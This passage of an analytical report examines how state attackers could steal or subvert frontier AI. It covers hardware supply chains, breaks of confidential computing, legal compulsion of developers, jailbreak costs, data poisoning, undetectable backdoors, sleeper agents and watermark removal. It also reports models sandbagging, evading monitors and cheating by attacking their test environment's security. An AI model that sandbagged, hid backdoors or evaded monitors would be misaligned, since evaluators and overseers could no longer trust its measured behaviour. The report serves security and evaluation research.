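Buyers have the least choice over who manufactures their chips. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, so a developer that distrusted it would struggle to switch. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Doing so unnoticed would take rare skill and probably inside help, so even a capable state might attack an easier link in the supply chain.

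Firmware signing may be one safeguard that stops commercial attackers but fails against states. The draft SL5 standard requires AI chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. This stops outsiders, but it gives whoever can compel or infiltrate the manufacturer a way to install firmware that every chip will accept.

A state can also tamper with servers while they are being shipped. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, adding surveillance devices and sending it on. A state can do this without the manufacturer's knowledge.

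Power and cooling equipment is more useful for sabotage than for theft, since a state that can switch it off can stop a data centre without accessing the model. RAND already expects a developer at SL3 to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

Open-source projects often have no customers to lose. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer. That patience led many researchers to suspect a state, but nobody has publicly proved it. Outsiders can tamper with training data as well as code.

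### What confidential computing protects

Many developers keep model weights on a cloud company's machines. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the customer's part of the memory with keys that the cloud company's software never receives.

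In systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, confidential computing covers the main processor, the AI chips and the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). It protects the model's weights, users' questions and the model's answers.

Before sending the weights, a developer needs to know that the distant machine really has these protections switched on. The machine proves this through a process called attestation:

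1. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software that it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If both are correct, the developer releases the key that unlocks the weights.

This helps against a hacker who takes over the cloud company's software, or an administrator who abuses it. The developer doesn't have to trust the cloud company as much, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer more, along with any government that has power over that manufacturer.

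Attestation is also better at proving what a machine runs than where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of the Technical University of Dresden found that a customer could check a genuine server and still end up sending data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Such a gap could help a state divert a developer's data to its own machines.

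### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not promise that confidential computing will withstand someone who attaches equipment to the server. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that this equipment can be cheap.

In September 2025, the Belgian university KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers, using a device that cost less than 50 euros. They said the weakness was in the hardware's design, which makes it hard to fix, and that an attack may leave no trace.

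A month later, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that also works on newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the figure at around $170,000. The researchers could also run AI software without Nvidia's protections while the machine still passed attestation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, noted that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. This requirement would hinder a burglar, but a cloud company already controls the operating systems on its servers.

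In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts, not counting design and labour, to interfere with protected machines on current Intel and AMD servers. On the Intel servers, they could forge the evidence that a customer checks before trusting a machine. They wrote that an attacker might get the brief access needed through a data-centre insider, by tampering with equipment during delivery, or by legal compulsion.

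Intel's response to the October findings, *TEE.fail* (2025), treats such physical attacks as "out of scope". AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. Some academic designs also exclude physical attacks, including *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models to outsiders, which trusts Nvidia's hardware.

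The chipmakers have practical reasons for this, as stronger memory protection can slow a computer down. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel once sold a version for consumer machines that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because it hurt performance. It concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. It also says that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, because somebody has to install the device on the machine itself.

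A data centre's guards deter criminals far more than the price of the device needed for a physical attack does. A burglar who enters risks prison, and few technicians would take that risk for a stranger. A state can recruit a technician and offer protection afterwards, or order the data centre's owner to let its agents in. Against physical attacks, confidential computing therefore depends on the threat of punishment, which states can often avoid, even though its encryption makes it look like a hard limit.

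Guards and locks do not protect against every weakness either. In November 2025, another group of researchers notified Intel, Anthropic, OpenAI and others of a weakness in Intel's system that a malicious cloud operator could exploit with software alone.

Confidential computing is still worth having in a building that the developer controls or can trust. RAND recommended it for SL4 in 2024, before these findings, but alongside stronger guarding and a ban on devices near the machines. It is weakest in a data centre whose operator or host government may be the attacker, which is where a developer would most like to rely on it.

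### What the draft SL5 standard asks of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them or can physically attack the hardware. Under their draft, each chip would have:

- an identity and secret keys that the manufacturer builds in and the server cannot read
- control over its own memory, so that the server cannot override its decision to refuse access
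- encrypted connections to other AI chips
- a check that all code carries a valid signature before it runs
- protection against tampering wherever data exists unencrypted, which might include erasing the data when the chip detects an attack

Current chips are not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on protections in a separate main processor to control memory access and check code, so a weakness in an Intel or AMD product can undermine Nvidia's. Thiergart and colleagues also note that existing chips do not stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. They point to a promising research design, Ascend-CC, that removes the need to trust the main processor. It is named after the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips, which few American developers could use.

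The draft would also place the most sensitive machines in shielded racks, because states can extract information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off.

Manufacturers have to include most of the chip features in the design before production, so AI companies must ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable chips will arrive in time as an open question. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of one of its chip families, designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. These chips belong to AMD's AI Edge series, which it sells for equipment such as vehicles and machines. They don't solve the problem for large data centres, but they show that a major manufacturer will build such protection when it sees a market.

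### Legal power over companies and sites

In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief and warns that a government acting within its own borders is harder to stop. Guards and two-person rules work against a thief, but a government would give its order to the managers, who can tell the guards to step aside.

Many governments can legally compel companies to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies secretly compel American communications companies to help them collect foreigners' messages. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers order companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption they have applied themselves. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British users after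 reportedly receiving such an order.

Companies in the United States and Britain can challenge these orders before independent judges, though often in closed hearings. A Chinese company is much less likely to succeed. The American and British laws mainly concern communications and stored data, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a model's weights.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how a government can pressure a domestic AI developer. The US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which the company had ruled out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. The department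 then applied the label, and the company sued.

Although the dispute was over the use of a model rather than possession of its weights, a government that can threaten a company's business has less need to steal from it. Anthropic could refuse publicly and go to court. Those options protect a company from its own government better than any limit on outgoing data, but they don't help if the order is secret and the company obeys it.

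Building data centres abroad gives the host government similar power. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's national security adviser chaired G42, the company building the site. A host government controls the police, the electricity supply and the visas of foreign staff. RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and a host could attempt either without sending anyone across a border.

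The host could also lose access to American chips and the engineers who maintain them if the United States caught it copying a model. That risk discourages theft, but not when the host expects to keep the theft secret or wants one model more than years of future chips. A supplier's fear of losing customers has a similar effect and similar limits. A developer can limit the damage by sending to sites the host can reach only models whose theft it could accept.

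### Diverse suppliers, inspection and trusted manufacture

Using several suppliers reduces the risk of theft only if an attacker has to compromise all of them, as with the draft standard's paired encryption devices. If a developer runs its model on chips from two suppliers, with a full copy of the weights on each kind, a state needs to compromise only one. If the state has an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each supplier, its chance of compromising at least one rises to 19 per cent.

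A second chip supplier still protects a developer against a supply cut-off, and comparing results from the two suppliers' chips may reveal sabotage. But both suppliers may use the same factory. Thiergart and colleagues ask for supplier diversity only "where feasible", and for other protections where the market offers too little choice. They also want security requirements to cover the suppliers' own suppliers, several steps back, though a developer has little influence there.

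The draft calls for physical inspection with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, and asks developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If a state has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Even if the state has altered every chip, the inspectors still have to recognise the change. The Defense Science Board said that finding planted flaws in complex systems was extremely difficult and too expensive. Counterfeit parts, which are usually much cruder than planted flaws, had already spread widely through American military systems.

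For SL5, RAND would accept hardware only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Few AI companies can design a competitive chip, and none of the leading ones owns a factory that could make it. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme approves chip manufacturers, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract. A US-vetted factory would better protect an American developer against China or Russia. It would also give Washington more influence over the developer's chips, so a foreign customer might reasonably prefer a different supplier.

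Intelligence can sometimes reveal what inspection misses. After the tip-off about the typewriters in Moscow, American analysts shipped the embassy's equipment to the United States and used X-rays to find the hidden devices. An AI company has no spies, so it depends on a government for such a warning. But a government that planted the flaw, or wants to use it, has good reason not to warn the company.

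## Evaluations and the attacker they stand in for

Developers decide how much protection a model needs partly by testing it. Some tests measure what the model could help a person do, and others measure how well its safeguards resist attack. In both cases the testers stand in for an attacker, so the result depends on how much skill, time and access they assume that attacker has.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to make cyberattacks much worse. Each scenario in it explicitly names an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the developer tests whether the model would let that person work as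 effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

The template starts with the least sophisticated scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is sensible for a weak model but less informative about a strong one, because an expert team may need help with only one step of an attack, while a non-expert given the same help may still fail at the others. The method also compares each attacker with the next tier up, so it has no comparison for the most capable intelligence services, which are already in the top tier.

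Evaluations commonly make four assumptions that suit a cost-sensitive attacker better than a state:

- The people who gain most from the model have little skill or money.
- An attacker puts about as much effort into breaking the safeguards as the testers did.
- The model stays on its owner's computers, and nobody else retrains it.
- The developer is honest and nobody has tampered with the training data.

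### Whose abilities the danger thresholds measure

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that help people with basic technical training. A model crosses the higher one if it lets "a well-resourced team" develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do it. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A small state programme would fit that description, but so would a rich terrorist group, and neither threshold mentions states.

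An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, included a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs". It covered help to expert teams, such as designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. The current policy mentions top-tier states only when it recommends safeguards for models that can automate research.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking doesn't specify an attacker, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess who would use the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

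| Threshold | Attacker it names |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "A well-resourced team" |
| Anthropic, automated research | None, but the recommended safeguards should cover users "backed by top-tier states" |
| Anthropic, advanced weapons work (2025, since replaced) | "Moderately resourced state programs" |
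| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | None |

OpenAI's other documents mention both weak and strong attackers. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* discusses misuse by "people with minimal expertise" and by "highly skilled actors". The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk partly as making attacks easier for newcomers and partly as making attacks more damaging. The second part could apply to a state that already has skilled hackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety policy, so these definitions may change.

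Anthropic said it focused on people with basic training because help at that level "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage. A government with a weapons programme can already cause such damage and would gain little from that help. Anthropic also assumed states would gain little when it excluded them from ASL-3.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, partly support this reasoning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for a virology task. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who used only the internet. But AISI also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people fix problems with laboratory experiments. If a model gives better advice than an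 expert, a team of experts may benefit from it too.

That score doesn't show how much a weapons programme would gain, because its specialists may have years of practical experience that a test of written advice doesn't measure. The states that would gain most are probably those with money and ambition but few specialists. Anthropic's 2025 threshold described such states fairly well, but the current policy leaves evaluators to decide whether a "well-resourced team" includes them.

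### What a few hours of testing can show

OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It released the model after strengthening its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that access to the most advanced hacking abilities would be more limited at first. Whether such a release is safe against states depends on how hard the safeguards are to break.

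Testers often measure this by looking for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI has found one in every system it has tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a different model tested six months later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

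*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured cost in money instead. In July 2026 the team, who work with the AI testing and research organisation FAR.AI, tried 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques on four leading models, then 500 combinations guided by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

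| Tester and model | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier model, biology | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, model released six months later, biology | More than 7 hours | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5, hacking (reported by The Decoder) | 6 hours | Yes |
| Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 | About $58 | Yes |
| Timm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 | Yes |
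| Timm and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 combinations each | No |

Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But for a state, seven hours is about one working day for one specialist. A standard state operation (OC4) has 100 people for a year, or roughly 180,000 working hours, more than 25,000 times as many.

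The results for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on who tested it. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the specific problems that AISI reported, which may explain part of the difference, but AISI still expected further testing to uncover similar problems.

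The two groups also tested against different attackers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adapt to a model's replies, because these are often more complex and expensive. They describe their test as a minimum standard and warn that passing it "does not guarantee a secure model". A state can afford the methods they left out. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

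Skill also made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. On Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the share from 2 to 46 per cent. On the two models with the strongest safeguards, experts found nothing that random search had missed.

Some developers now run much larger searches themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100s, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, which is RAND's maximum budget for a criminal syndicate's whole operation. RAND's maximum for a standard state operation is ten times higher, so a state could afford a larger search than OpenAI's.

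OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one kind of result in a way that suits this problem. It shows how often the model gives no unsafe help in any attempt, as the number of attempts the attacker can make grows. A single average can hide the effect of repeated attempts. On a separate set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 99 per cent chance in 50.

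Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker also has to get past classifiers and avoid having the account closed. Testers may be less likely to be banned, since the developer invited them. But they report the weaknesses they find so that the developer can fix them, whereas a state's specialists would keep a working jailbreak secret and use it for as long as it lasted. Passing an evaluation therefore means that people with a given budget and methods failed in a given period, but the developer can't infer from this how long a permanent team would need.

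A state may not need a jailbreak if it can wait for open-weight models to catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI argues that good safeguards on the best models still give defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The benefit is smaller against a state, which can use its own specialists in the meantime, but a few months can be enough to fix many of the flaws a new model would find.

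Outsiders may soon have fewer figures for judging this progress. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may have reason for caution, because a government institute that finds a jailbreak also gives its own government knowledge of how to misuse the model. Without AISI's tests, though, the public has to rely more on the developers' own results.

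### Safeguards after someone else retrains the model

Developers also test alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals and respects the limits they intended. OpenAI gave Astra its hardest hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether it would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence about Astra as OpenAI trained it, but it doesn't show how a stolen copy would behave after a state had retrained it.

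The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, notes that retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo its safety training. Refusals are therefore a weak barrier against anyone who has the weights, including criminals.

Some developers try instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They can remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that retraining on a small dataset may restore that knowledge. They can also filter the material out of the training data.

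The strongest public evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models what had been left out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times better than earlier methods that add safeguards after training. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities.

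That test was large by academic standards, but a state could afford a vastly larger one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One leading AI chip can do that in less than a day, for under $100 at typical rental prices. A state operation with $10 million could pay for 100,000 such runs.

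However, an attacker here is probably limited by access to the missing knowledge rather than by computing power, because restoring what a model never learned requires a source for it. Novices don't have one, so filtering is promising against them. A government with a weapons programme may have better material than the filter removed, but then it has less need to get that knowledge from the model. Filtering is therefore well suited to stopping the attacker in Anthropic's lower threshold, but it does little to limit a state that wants the model for its general research skill.

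Filtering has other weaknesses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user supplies it in a question. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model may work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, and that much of the relevant science is also essential for medicine. AISI calls the evidence for filtering early and says it is unclear how well it works in practice.

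OpenAI assumed a stronger attacker before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's expertise and training systems to make gpt-oss as good as they could at biology and hacking. The retrained version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

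Few evaluations come closer to testing against a state, because OpenAI's researchers are probably as good at this work as any government's. The evaluation also didn't rely on the model's refusals. Its result was reassuring because the model's ability was limited, so it would not apply to a much more capable model. The result also reflects what OpenAI could achieve in 2025, whereas a government that downloaded gpt-oss can keep the weights and try again with better methods for as long as it likes.

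The Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026 and whose weights became public in November. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so general progress added about six times as much to the score as the filtering took away. A state's hacking unit could also try to restore the missing ability by training the model on material from its own operations.

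### Poisoned training data

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves in use as it did in their tests. An attacker can make that assumption false by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. Testers who don't know the signal will probably never see the behaviour.

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Researchers once expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

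In one experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense when they met a certain phrase. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a more useful backdoor, or for the far larger models that leading companies sell.

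If the result applies to larger models, the size of the training data is not much of a barrier to attackers, since even an amateur can write 250 documents. Developers then depend on filtering the data and controlling who can add to it. States have an advantage against both defenses because they can put an insider at the developer or at a company that supplies data, and can spend years making a source look trustworthy.

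### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Someone who controls the training itself can do more than poison the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. A test is efficient if the time it needs doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

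The paper contains two main proofs, which assume different amounts of access:

| | Tester can only ask questions | Tester can see the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories | Only certain simple models, trained by a particular method |
| What must be true | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard to solve |
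| What the tester cannot do | Find any input on which the honest and altered models differ | Tell the altered model from an honest one |

In both cases mathematics protects the attacker instead of the defender. Someone without the secret key cannot find the backdoor by spending more on tests, just as a thief cannot read an encrypted file by buying more computers. The proof that covers testers with full access could fail if AI systems find better ways to solve lattice problems. The theoretical attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not undermine the proof, because it concerns lattices with a special structure that the proof doesn't require.

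Both proofs show that good results on any number of questions can't guarantee a model is free of backdoors. A customer who can only send questions to a model therefore has to trust whoever trained it, along with any government that can give that company orders. This applies to a European hospital using an American model and to an American start-up using a Chinese one, although the start-up may be able to download the weights and examine them. Neither proof shows that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from testers who can inspect its weights.

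Experiments with real language models have had mixed results. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to have hidden behaviours and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that simple measurements of these models' internal activity could predict very accurately when the hidden behaviour was about to appear. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a backdoor an opponent had designed to evade it.

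More recent work searches for backdoors when the signal is not known in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits two properties of poisoned models. They tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and they process the signal in an unusual way. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. An intelligence service could also test its own backdoors against published scanners and use only those the scanners miss.

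### Dishonest developers

A developer can also mislead testers by submitting a model that performs below its ability. AISI found that some models, when told to, can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on harmless tasks. This underperformance was harder to detect when researchers had trained the model to imitate a weaker one. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

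AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that openly reasoned about underperforming on its own initiative. The more immediate concern is therefore that a person will order a model to underperform. A government might want a domestic company's model to look harmless, for instance to get it past a foreign regulator or to hide a military advantage. There is no publicly known case of a government doing this, but a test that relies on the developer's cooperation would be poorly suited to detecting one.

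Anthropic's current policy accounts for dishonesty among a company's leaders. For models that can automate research, it recommends controls that would restrict every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its own development logs, including for suspicious training data. These measures would make it harder for one person to secretly plant a backdoor, but they offer less protection if a government can order the people who run the controls to ignore it.

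Outside testers can do much better if they have full access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But each tester who is given the weights is another person a state could recruit to steal them. A developer could reduce that risk by having testers work on its own protected machines, although the testers would then have to trust that the model on those machines is the one it sells.

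## Watermarks and content labels

People often can't tell that a model made the text, pictures or videos they see. The two main ways developers can help are to hide a watermark in the output and to attach a signed record of where a file came from.

Most people who use a commercial chatbot leave its watermark in place, because removing it takes effort and gains them nothing. A state running a covert influence campaign wants the watermark gone, and may use a model that never added one.

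### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a design that researchers still use. A language model writes one token at a time, often choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. The watermark changes that choice slightly:

1. Before each token, software uses a key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part.
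2. The software raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.
3. A detector with the same key repeats the splits and counts the green tokens in a text.

The detector doesn't need the model itself. If the two parts are equal in size, about half the tokens in a text by someone without the key will be green. Suppose a text has 200 words, each of them one token, and the detector finds 130 green ones instead of the expected 100:

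*z* = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2

The *z* score measures how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a score this high in about one text in 90,000. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in every 100,000 unmarked texts. A teacher checking 30 essays would rarely see a false flag, but a platform checking 100 million human posts a day would wrongly flag about 3,000.

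In an experiment with 200-token texts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found about 160 green tokens on average and detected 98.4 per cent of the watermarked texts. Shorter texts are harder to detect. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, a text needs about 180 tokens to reach the detection threshold, and a 50-word post scores only 2.1. A stronger preference for green tokens makes short posts detectable but can make the writing worse.

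The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", whichever part of the vocabulary that word is in. For the same reason, computer code and famous quotations leave little room for a hidden signal. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the same scheme and test to study how reliable detection is.

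Google's SynthID has had the largest public trial. Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini answers, some watermarked and some not, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Nature Asia reports that the version designed to preserve quality did not make the answers worse, and that the watermark required almost no extra computing. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID works best on longer and more varied answers. The trial showed that a company can watermark a popular chatbot without annoying its users, but it did not test whether an opponent could remove the watermark.

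### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a record to a file instead of hiding a signal in it. The record can state which camera or AI system made the file and how someone edited it. It includes a digital fingerprint of the content, and the camera or software signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

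To forge the signature without the secret key, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that is out of reach on any ordinary budget. The record is much easier to lose. Many websites discard it when they process an upload, so viewers can infer little about a picture from a missing record.

Companies increasingly use both watermarks and content labels. Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google is adopting the C2PA standard and working with OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others on its transparency tools.

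### The proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone trying to keep their watermark from being detected in a long text would generally have to change at least a quarter of the tokens. That would be tedious for a person, but another language model can easily rewrite the text.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a more general result. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They showed that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

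- The attacker can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of them can reach a wide range of other good answers.

The proof relies on the need to avoid false accusations. A detector that rarely flags other people's work must leave most possible good answers unmarked, so an attacker always has plenty of them to reach. Keeping the key secret doesn't help, and the attacker's tools can be weaker than the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

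They also tested the idea on three text watermarks. The average score for the watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues fell from 6.2 to 1.6, far below the threshold of 4. When GPT-4 compared the original and altered texts, it rated the originals only slightly better.

The proof doesn't establish how much effort removal takes in a particular case. Removal also gives the attacker a different answer of equal quality, which suits a student who needs any good essay better than a propagandist who needs an exact statement. The second assumption can fail when a question has only one good answer, although nobody can watermark such an answer either.

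The proof also does not rule out weak watermarks, which survive copying and limited editing. Zhang and colleagues think these can keep AI text out of training data and make misinformation more expensive to produce, but that they "will not foil a determined attacker". A watermark therefore works by raising an attacker's costs, even though its detector relies on mathematics.

Later research suggests that defeating watermarks costs little. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich reported that an attacker with less than $50 could remove or imitate leading text watermarks more than 80 per cent of the time. For images, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 cutting the best detection rate among the watermarks they tested to 43 per cent. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) found that green-and-red watermarks in computer code fail if someone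 disguises the code.

RAND assumes that even an amateur attacker can spend up to $1,000, so these results put watermark removal within almost anyone's budget. Researchers got them in the laboratory, and companies can change their watermarks in response. But a company would have to raise the cost of removal many times over before it mattered to a criminal group, let alone a government.

### Models that add no watermark

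For a government, generating text without a watermark is simpler than removing the watermark afterward. The software that runs a model normally adds the watermark while the model is writing, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. A government can train its own model or download an open-weight one, which also prevents a provider from monitoring its use.

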